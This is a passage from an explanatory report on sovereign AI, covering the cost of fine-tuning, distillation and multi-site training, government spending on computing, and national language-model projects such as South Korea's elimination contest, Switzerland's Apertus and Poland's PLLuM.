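Fine-tuning is cheaper still. In early 2025 a team led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford chose 1,000 difficult questions and fine-tuned an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on worked answers to them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $20 at the November 2026 price of $2.95 per chip-hour. The original model correctly answered 8 of the 30 questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the fine-tuned model answered 15.

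The $20 does not include the cost of training the original model. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size means about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used for the whole of A.X K1. The thousand examples probably taught the model to work for longer and check its steps, using knowledge it already had, since so few examples could hardly have taught it mathematics. The method is much worse at adding new knowledge, such as a country's case law. For that, Lu and colleagues describe connecting a bought model to a private database and having it answer from the documents there, which requires no training.

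The Stanford team got the worked answers from one of Google's reasoning models, so the project was also an example of distillation.

### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the weaker one the student. The simplest method is to send the teacher many questions, save its answers, discard the bad ones and fine-tune the student on the rest. This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even with a closed model behind an API. A more informative method uses the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "sofa" nearly the same probability as "couch", the student can learn from a single example that both words fit. But providers of closed models rarely reveal all these probabilities, so developers mostly use the second method with their own models or with open-weight ones.

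DeepSeek tested how much distillation helps by fine-tuning several small models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with R1's answers. For comparison, it trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, so the model had to find good methods by trial and error. This model scored 47% on a mathematics competition, while the distilled version, which started from the same weights, scored 72.6%. Small models seem to learn good reasoning more easily by copying it than by discovering it. Copying also takes much less computing, not counting what DeepSeek had already used to train R1.

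A developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs depends on the teacher's quality and its provider's terms. The student picks up the teacher's mistakes and seldom becomes better than the teacher overall, at least without further training. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and American firms accuse Chinese rivals of using outputs this way on a large scale. A provider can also close a customer's account. Developers can avoid most of the legal risk by using open-weight teachers with permissive licences.

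Distillation is common even in models trained from scratch. For A.X K1, SK Telecom used its own models and other developers' open models to rewrite difficult documents as step-by-step reasoning. It also extracted knowledge from "teacher models" by having them write explanations of technical topics. For A.X K2, it generated new text with stronger open models as well as its own. It would be hard to determine how much of the two models' knowledge came from other companies' models.

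### Training across many sites

Adapting an existing model takes less computation than training one from scratch. Some developers instead try to do the full computation on chips spread across different locations.

This is difficult because the chips have to stay synchronised. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on a different batch of text, then all the groups combine their results before any of them continues. In A.X K1's training, this happened roughly every 45 seconds. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the results can come to 40 gigabytes each time, which is manageable inside a data centre but impractical over the internet.

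Prime Intellect, a start-up in San Francisco, used a method from DeepMind to reduce the data that sites exchange when they train a model together. Each site trains its own copy of the model for 100 steps, then the sites average their changes and all continue from the result. Prime Intellect also compressed each number it sent from 32 bits to 8. Communicating a hundredth as often, with messages a quarter of the size, reduced the traffic about 400-fold. In late 2024 the company used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Thirty contributors lent computing power, and the run took 42 days, with up to 14 machines on three continents working at once.

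INTELLECT-1 showed that the method works, but it used only 6 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, about 3% of A.X K1's, and its scores were close to those of open models from the year before. The method saves on buildings and networks and lets people use chips that would otherwise sit idle, but the chips still cost money. The developer also relies on strangers, whose machines may drop out or, in an open scheme, send back faulty results.

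Prime Intellect went back to a single site to train INTELLECT-3, its strongest model of 2025, which it released that November. It took a base model from the Chinese start-up Zhipu and trained it further, mostly by reinforcement learning, on a cluster of 512 H200 chips over two months. If the cluster ran the whole time, the training used over 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $5 million at November 2026 prices. Further training of an existing model can cost anything from $20 to several million dollars.

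The largest firms also spread training over several sites, but for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. They did so to use more chips than one site could provide, so progress in multi-site training may help them as much as it helps smaller developers.

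### Why costs are rising and falling at once

The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 3.1). More recent data suggest growth has continued at close to that pace. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, or about a doubling every year. Training compute has grown faster than cost, at around five times a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

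A budget that would have covered a tenth of the cost of the leading training run in 2023 would therefore cover about a hundredth in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that nearly every country would be unable to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and these numbers support that conclusion.

The cost of any given level of ability is falling. Epoch AI found that the price users pay per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. For training, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

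SK Telecom built two models about seven months apart, which makes them useful for comparing training costs. It trained the second, A.X K2, on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours, a third of A.X K1's total. At late-November prices from EconoTimes, training would cost about $8 million for A.X K2 and $18 million for A.X K1. SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 still did better on every test, by more than 30 percentage points on some.

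Newer chips brought renters little benefit in 2026 because they cost so much more to rent. The table shows how much arithmetic $12 million, Cottier's estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run, buys at different times. The last two rows use AWS's prices and the average speeds that SK Telecom achieved.

| When | Guide | Price per chip-hour | FLOP for $12 million | Largest known language-model run |
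|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Not published | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 × 10²⁴ (GPT-3) |
| Late 2025 | A.X K1, on H200s | $4.52 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 500 × 10²⁴ (Grok 4) |
| Autumn 2026 | A.X K2, on B200s | $12.36 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | At least 500 × 10²⁴ |

In 2020, $12 million bought enough computation to train the largest language model in the world. By late 2025 it bought over six times as much, but that was only 1/250 of the computation used in the largest training run. Over the following year the amount hardly changed. A developer paying EconoTimes' lower price of $9.52 an hour for a B200 would have got 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a modest gain. A developer that kept renting H200s from AWS in Seoul would have got about a quarter less than in late 2025, because the price had risen by 38%.

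Most of A.X K2's improvement must therefore have come from something other than cheaper computing. SK Telecom credits better data, with more examples of programming and of models using software tools. Stronger open models from other developers generated part of that data, so SK Telecom benefited from training runs it had not paid for.

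## What are governments paying for?

Governments mostly pay for computing infrastructure, which makes up 59% of the projects in CNAS's index. This includes data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give companies and researchers time on chips. Only 32% of projects build or adapt models, though many governments could afford a training run like A.X K1's, at $10 million to $20 million. The remaining 9% collect or share data. Infrastructure made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

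### How fast the programmes have spread

The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by June 2026. Governments announced 51 projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any half-year, and 41 in the first half of 2026, which is still more than in all of 2024. CNAS dates each project by its announcement, so the recent totals include some that are still mostly plans. For example, the index includes Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million supercomputer project for health research, although CNAS could not list its chips or performance.

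Better searching explains a little of the growth. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, in consensusdrift, a newsletter by one of the index's authors, reports that the first edition of the index had 139 projects in April 2026. The update added 45, so at least four of them must be older projects that the compilers had missed.

In 2023 the index covered 16 governments, most of them wealthy. Ten countries entered it for the first time in the latest update, including Cambodia, Ghana and Papua New Guinea. But 40% of countries support only one project, and the ten most active countries have nearly 40% of all projects. India has the most, with 11.

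Counting supercomputers instead of projects gives a different ranking. Stanford HAI found that Europe and Central Asia went from 3 public or public-private AI supercomputers in 2018 to 44 in 2025, just ahead of North America with 41. East Asia and the Pacific had 27 excluding China, Latin America had 8, and the Middle East and North Africa had 3. South Asia had only 2, although India leads the world in projects. Timing explains some of this gap, because India added four infrastructure programmes in 2026, after Stanford's count ended. Stanford HAI also leaves out planned machines and does not account for differences in size.

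### Money announced and money spent

Ten countries provide about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and nearly two-thirds of the total comes from two of them, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Few countries outside the top ten have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars. These shares depend on what governments publish. For example, South Korea's total excludes its grants for A.X K1 because nobody disclosed the amount.

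The totals also combine early plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because, CNAS warns, the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. Its entry for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud gives a budget of $3.54 billion. If all of that went on the project's 4,000 or so Nvidia chips, each would cost nearly $900,000, perhaps twenty times the market price. The $3.54 billion matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025 for its entire government digital strategy up to 2027, so CNAS probably assigned the whole strategy's budget to one cloud project. CNAS was more careful with the University of Cape Town's shared computers for African researchers, where it lists a $4.2 million grant and not the $78 million partnership behind it.

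Signed contracts are stronger evidence, though they cover less. Stanford HAI counted about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts across Europe from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain and $320 million from France. The Abu Dhabi entry alone is nearly as large as the European total.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled one of the biggest projects announced, a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. In December 2026 a G42 subsidiary announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was about to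 start testing their power, cooling and equipment before use, as Telecompaper reported in *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

Nineteen months after the announcement, the builders had completed the buildings for a fifth of the first phase, or 4% of the campus, but had not yet put them into service. That is close to schedule, since the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The 4 gigawatts planned after the first phase are much less certain. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people who said the UAE was rethinking the project after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres there in March. Later sites would probably be spread around the country, with some underground. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the details. Both accounts could be true, because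 two of the six people also expected the first phase to go ahead.

It is hard to say how much of the $30 billion is public money, given who controls G42. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China, in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

### How the money reaches a project

A government that wants to help local developers quickly can pay part of their computing bills. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Private cloud companies supply the chips at prices set through tenders, and approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies book time through a government portal. The government pays up to 40% of the bill. In late 2025 it reported that more than 38,000 chips were available, at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (75 cents) an hour.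 This approach saves India from building everything itself, but it owns few of the chips, and the same budget buys fewer hours if rental prices rise, as they did in 2026.

Other governments own the computers and give away time on them. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers a start-up up to a million chip-hours on Britain's public supercomputers. A million chip-hours is worth about $3 million at the November 2026 rental price for Nvidia's H100, and is nearly 40% of what SK Telecom used to pre-train A.X K1. The European Union's 19 "AI factories", most of them attached to public supercomputers, give small companies free support.

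The EU now wants much larger sites but doesn't want to pay for them up front. In July 2026 it invited private consortia to build up to seven "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum size as 75,000 advanced chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three. The consortia must raise the money, and public bodies promise to buy some of the computing time once the machines are running. A consortium can show this promise to lenders as guaranteed income.

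The EU's promised funding can cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must contribute at least as much (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Most of the €30 billion reported in headlines depends on later decisions. The table combines Open Future's figures with the totals in Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026).

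| Source of money | Amount | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | €1 billion | Committed |
| Member states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Expected to match the EU |
| EU budget from 2028 | €4 billion | Budget not yet adopted |
| Member states, later phase | About €4 billion | Depends on the EU's share |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Hoped for |

Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November, the Commission had received no bids and moved the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was probably less serious than it looked, because companies tend to submit bids of this size at the last moment. Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*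 (2026). EuroHPC JU, the EU body in charge, expects to choose winners in early 2027 and to have the sites working within 18 months of that (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

Open Future's main objection is to who can buy the rest of the computing time. The tender allows the big global cloud companies to be major customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Consortia that depend on a few large customers must explain how they will find others over time. But if European demand grows slowly, public money could help build data centres that mostly serve the American companies the EU wants to depend on less.

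A state can also buy part of a company. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, on the same terms as private investors, so taxpayers share in any profit or loss. It also offers fast-tracked visas, access to national datasets, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. The maximum investment, about $13 million, would pay for roughly one training run like A.X K1's. Canada's June 2026 AI strategy promised a similar fund of C$500 million, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). The stake in Cohere that Canada agreed to buy four months later could cost three times as much.

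Governments can use procurement to support a product that isn't ready yet. In its £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, Britain set aside £750 million for a supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. It reserved £150 million of the chip money as an advance commitment to buy new designs from start-ups and British firms, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. A young chip company struggles to raise money without customers, and few customers will order an unproven chip. A promised order helps with both problems, but the government may get a slower supercomputer if the new chips perform poorly.

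### The reasons governments give

CNAS groups governments' motives under security, the economy, culture and autonomy, and Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) has a similar list. Most governments cite several of these motives. When Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched the hardware plan, she called AI "the defining currency of economic and hard power" (ITPro, *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*). The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), published two days later, puts more weight on the economy and calls for a state that works with business to drive "opportunity and growth".

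Spain's 2022 language programme, "New Economy of Language", has commercial as well as cultural aims. South Korea's competition also has a cultural aim, and SK Telecom stresses both Korean language and culture and less reliance on foreign models in its report on A.X K1.

Autonomy is the main theme of Canada's strategy, which says that "Government operations rely on infrastructure Canada does not own". *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, justifies the gigafactories partly on the grounds that the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products and services. British MPs have warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.

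Some of these motives fit the projects better than others. Only one in five governments in the index supports a project with an explicit data component, although a model needs a lot of text to learn a language well. That count understates the effort governments put into data, because text is cheap compared with chips and some model projects collect their own. Still, a government that mainly wanted a chatbot fluent in its language would be unlikely to start with a data centre. Security and economic aims explain the computers better, since ministries want somewhere safe to process secret files and a new data centre brings visible investment.

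### Complaints about repackaging and size

Some headline sums include old or private money. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* praised British announcements worth "over £4bn in a single week". The corporate pledges it listed included £2 billion from AMD over five years, about £1.7 billion from the cloud company Nebius, and £2 billion from Nvidia that had first been announced the previous September. EuroHPC JU says it deliberately mixes public and private money in its own scheme because public orders reduce investors' risk and so attract investment that would not otherwise be made. That is plausible, but nobody can test it until investors sign agreements.

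The public sums are also small next to private investment. American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so their average daily investment exceeded the UK fund's entire £500 million. The law firm CMS judged a related British grants programme too small "to rival American hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies), though it approved of paying for shared datasets and laboratories that no single company would fund.

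The UK fund says Britain "does not need to build every model" and can instead set the conditions under which people trust them. It also looks for model designs that need less computing. The plan is sensible for a country that wants a profitable AI industry on a limited budget. It does less to address the MPs' worry about losing access, because a British company that tests models still needs somebody to supply them. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting similarly told SC Media UK that businesses can gain a good deal of control through domestic hosting and open-weight models, but remain dependent if foreign companies control the most capable ones.

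## What have national language-model projects produced?

By June 2026, governments outside the United States and China were backing about 63 projects to build or adapt AI models, according to CNAS. Most produce open-weight models. Of the 50 government-backed projects that consensusdrift counted in January, 37 had published their weights and six more had promised to. Only three were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam. It is much harder to find out who uses the models, because few developers publish more than a download count.

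CNAS found 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and 25 that name the base model they started from. It puts the from-scratch share at about 40%, although 21 of 63 projects is a third. The difference may come from projects that both train from scratch and build on existing models. There were four of these in January, and adding them to the 21 would bring the share to almost exactly 40%.

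About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. South Korea's are much larger.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea uses an elimination contest to develop language models from scratch. The science ministry announced it in June 2025, aiming for models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. In August it chose five teams from 15 applicants: LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. The ministry planned to grade the teams about every six months, drop the weakest each time and give its resources to the others, until two remained.

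*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's total budget for the contest at about $350 million. For the first round, the ministry rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver, which were both contestants, and passed them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data. Most of this went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and each team also got about $2 million to buy data of its own. The ministry offered each team a further $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

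Benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and user tests for 25. LG won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI came last and was eliminated. The ministry also disqualified Naver, for reasons other than its score.

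### What counted as "from scratch"

Naver's model could process images and sound as well as text. It used encoders, separate networks that turn a picture or a recording into numbers a language model can use. Naver had taken its encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose licences allowed this. The ministry accepted that teams could use open-source tools and foreign designs, but ruled that a team had to train every component itself from newly initialised weights.

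According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their models. Digital Today reported that the ministry's earlier guidance had required teams to do everything from design to pre-training and had excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. The guidance left unclear whether teams could use a borrowed encoder. Naver said it had its own encoders and could replace the Qwen ones at any time, but it accepted the decision and did not reapply. In September its consortium won a different state project to build a cybersecurity model with up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips over ten months, according to The Korea Times (2026).

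Two other teams had to defend their models. On 1 January the head of another Korean start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its first entry from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. He had found a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. These weights, which rescale the numbers that pass through a network, usually start at one and change little in training, so they can look alike in unrelated models. Upstage answered with a public verification, and its accuser apologised. Critics also pointed out similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a DeepSeek model. SK Telecom replied that the similarities were in the code for running the model and were unrelated to how it was trained, Digital Today reported.

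The ministry has been more lenient about teams reusing their own weights. Upstage copied a small part of Solar Open 2 from its previous model. LG went further, building its second entry, K-EXAONE 2.0, by enlarging its earlier model and keeping what that model had learned, according to Jeong (2026), in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'*. A literal requirement for newly initialised weights would have excluded both. In practice the ministry seems to forbid other developers' weights, which makes sense if it wants independence from foreign suppliers.

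The rule does not cover training data, for which the teams depend heavily on foreign sources. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists a free Nvidia collection as the largest source of the model's English web text. In the first stage of training, SK Telecom used 1.1 trillion of the about 1.4 trillion tokens it had gathered from Korean web pages, and 3.7 trillion of the 9.1 trillion English tokens available. It had nearly run out of Korean web text, so a larger model would need more English or synthetic (machine-written) text. Upstage's main training mixture was more than 80% English and 60% synthetic, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*.

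Solar Open 2 still has a practical advantage in Korean. Upstage designed its tokenizer for the language, and foreign models' tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text. A Korean company could therefore save a good deal on computing by using Solar Open 2, even if a foreign model were equally capable.

### The elimination of the highest-scoring model

The ministry held an extra selection to replace the two teams it had removed and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees and $17 million in funding. The four teams released their second-round models in July. In August the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had by far the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the four scores.

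| Team | Model | Total parameters | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | Less than half of A.X K2's | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry said that Motif was technically outstanding but weaker on usability and how widely people could apply its model. Kan and colleagues call the decision "baffling". They point out that the user tests were not blind, so testers may have favoured famous companies, and that some of the experts' criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", suit large firms. They also heard that reviewers worried about foreign investors taking Motif's technology abroad, which would be an odd concern because the contest requires teams to publish their models.

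The points system made an upset like this quite likely. The Intelligence Index accounted for 25 of the 100 points (Ahn, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only four points. That matches the gap the ministry reported between the best and worst teams on all the benchmarks together. The gap in the user tests was five points, so they could cancel out the largest difference in benchmark results.

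Some observers suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, to check, and Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation. Motif objected to the contest result and asked for detailed scores. The objection evidently failed, because the same three teams were still in the contest in October. Each team is receiving about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of 2026, which would rent for roughly 40 billion won ($30 million).

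### A second Korean programme

The ministry said in August that the gap between Korean and leading models had narrowed. By late September it was reviewing whether to hold the last evaluation, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It then decided to continue and to choose two finalists in February 2027. It also announced a separate programme to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, about ten times the contest's budget.

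*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of the new money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the other 800 billion won would pay for training data. Participating companies must match the public investment. The second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said companies and experts had agreed that Korea could not catch up by dividing its chips among several teams. He also called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American firms and set a target close to the best Chinese models, according to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"* (Ahn, 2026). Korea therefore plans to spend ten times as much on what looks like a more modest goal than the one it set in 2025.

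The contest will now concentrate on models for particular industries and the public sector. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the two programmes can stay separate, because companies and agencies would choose the frontier model if it succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Both comments appear in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The ministry could reasonably reply that the contest trained the people who would build a frontier model, though that argument would be stronger if the ministry had found a place for Motif.

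There is some evidence that people use the Korean models. Lee reported that in August the ministry credited SK Telecom with large commercial deployments and Upstage with adding its model to Daum, a well-known web portal. The ministry gave no user numbers for either.

### Switzerland's Apertus

In Switzerland, the public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and made compliance with the law a main goal. They released it in September 2025 in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in the Alps supercomputer. By the six-times rule, the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times as much as A.X K1. The public already owned Alps, so the project did not need a separate budget for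 renting chips.

The Apertus technical report describes unusually strict rules for the training data. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated collectors should not copy. The Apertus team checked these files as they stood in January 2025 and removed sites that had opted out, even from copies of the web made years earlier, before the owners had objected. This removed about 8% of their English text. They also removed personal details such as email addresses.

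The developers also changed the training method to stop the model from reciting its sources. A model normally learns to predict every token in a passage, but they left about one token in fifty out of the loss calculation, so the model never practised predicting those tokens and could not easily learn a long passage word for word. This method, known as the Goldfish loss, lowers the risk of copying but still lets the model learn facts. Nobody can simply delete one person's details from a model's weights, so for deletion requests that arrive after training, the developers planned an output filter that users would update every six months.

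Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, the team also published the training code and the tools for rebuilding the dataset.

According to CNAS, the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the resulting model translates them better than Llama 4 Scout. Scout is not a very demanding comparison, since Meta released it in April 2025. But the canton needed a model that it could run without sending documents to an outside company, and a model well behind the frontier was good enough for this task.

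### India, the United Arab Emirates and Japan

India subsidises several teams. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a model from scratch and gave it subsidised time on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. The subsidy was reportedly worth about ₹99 crore ($11 million). A month later Sarvam released a separate 24-billion-parameter model, adapted from one of Mistral's. It got only a few hundred downloads in its first two days, and critics asked whether the government was paying for this kind of work.

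In February 2026, Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 105 billion and 30 billion parameters, at a summit in Delhi. It then published the weights under an Apache licence. The government agency that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, had agreed in 2025 to use Sarvam's software for spoken help in ten languages. Because that agreement came before the new models, it is evidence of demand for Sarvam's speech tools more than for its large language models.

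BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, showed a 17-billion-parameter model called Param2 at the same summit. The government has promised BharatGen roughly ₹1,000 crore ($115 million), about ten times Sarvam's subsidy, but the money must also fund speech and image models and, later, a much larger language model. BharatGen does not appear to have published user numbers.

In the United Arab Emirates, the state-funded Technology Innovation Institute stopped trying to build the largest open-weight model after its 180-billion-parameter Falcon of 2023 and turned to smaller ones. The Falcon 3 family had at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, had up to 34 billion. The institute publishes the weights under its own licence, which is similar to Apache but adds rules on acceptable use. In 2025 it reported more than 55 million downloads for the whole Falcon series.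 That is a large number for a national project, but automated systems often download the same model many times, so there were probably far fewer users.

Japan has spread its support more widely than the other two. Since February 2024 the economy ministry's GENIAC programme has paid part of the computing bills of dozens of companies and laboratories, some training models from scratch and others adapting existing ones. In December 2024 one early participant, the National Institute of Informatics, released a 172-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens. That works out at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than for A.X K1 a year later.

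Another participant, the start-up Preferred Networks, supplies a translation model to Japan's Digital Agency, which began offering it to civil servants through an internal AI service in late 2025. Japanese newspapers then reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a much larger domestic model. Japan, like South Korea, may therefore be moving from many small grants to one big investment.

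### A pooled European project and an abandoned British one

OpenEuroLLM is an attempt to have countries share the cost of building a model from scratch. It began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Prague. They plan to build open models covering all the official EU languages and several others. The EU is paying €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget, and public supercomputers provide computing time separately.

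Pooling resources makes sense for languages such as Maltese and Estonian, whose speakers could hardly pay for a large model alone. But it also splits a modest budget among 20 organisations, which get less than €2 million each on average and have to agree on the design. Early releases were small reference models with about 2 billion parameters, meant for comparing datasets. The project runs until early 2028, so it is too soon to expect much use of its main models. EuroLLM, a separate project with far fewer partners, had already released a 9-billion-parameter model for all 24 official EU languages in December 2024.

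Britain gave up on a national language model earlier. In April 2023, a month after the plans that commentators nicknamed "BritGPT", the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million and a mandate that included sovereign capability in AI models. It appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, who had predicted five years earlier that states would compete to control AI. Under Hogarth the taskforce turned to the risks of other developers' models. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, a well-regarded body that has tested models ever since. Turning to risks freed the taskforce from spending its £100 million trying to match companies with far more computing power.

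### Why other countries adapted existing models

Cost is the most common reason to start from another developer's weights, but the four projects in the table show that it was not always the main reason.

| Project | Main funder | Base model | Largest size | Licence | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | Singapore's government | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | 70 billion | Depends on the base | Indonesian companies built Sahabat-AI on it |
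| Latam-GPT | A regional development bank and Chile's AI centre | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Follows Meta's | Planned customer-service tools |
| PLLuM | Poland's digital ministry | Llama, Mistral and Mixtral | 70 billion | Varies, some versions non-commercial | Assistant in a government app |
| K2 Think, first version | Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Public chat website |

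Latam-GPT had the smallest budget, with a reported cost of about $550,000. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence led the project with institutions from across Latin America and launched the model in February 2026. The partners gathered roughly 300 billion tokens of regional text, including material that other developers had missed, and used it to train Meta's Llama 3.1 further. That is about 2% of the text Meta had used to train Llama 3.1, but training a model of this size from scratch would have cost far more than the partners could afford.

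Even the adaptation looks expensive for the budget. One pass through 300 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $1 million at the speed and rental price used to estimate A.X K1's cost. The team trained on Amazon's cloud and presumably either paid well below the market rate or used only part of the text. The centre does not appear to have published user numbers, but a Chilean company said at the launch that it would build customer-service tools on the model.

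Poland had 14.5 million złoty (about $3.6 million) and a clear customer in its own administration. A consortium led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology released PLLuM, a family of 18 models, in February 2025. Copyright determined much of the design, because the rights to some of the Polish training text allowed only non-commercial use. The developers trained some versions on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, but trained the versions that companies can use freely on only about 30 billion. A small country that respects copyright may therefore have to choose between a better model and one its businesses can use.

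PLLuM has probably reached more of the public than the other three. The city of Gdynia tested it in its offices, and around the end of 2025 the national government used it in an assistant for mObywatel, an app that holds digital identity documents. More than 10 million people have the app, but the number who have used the assistant could be much smaller.

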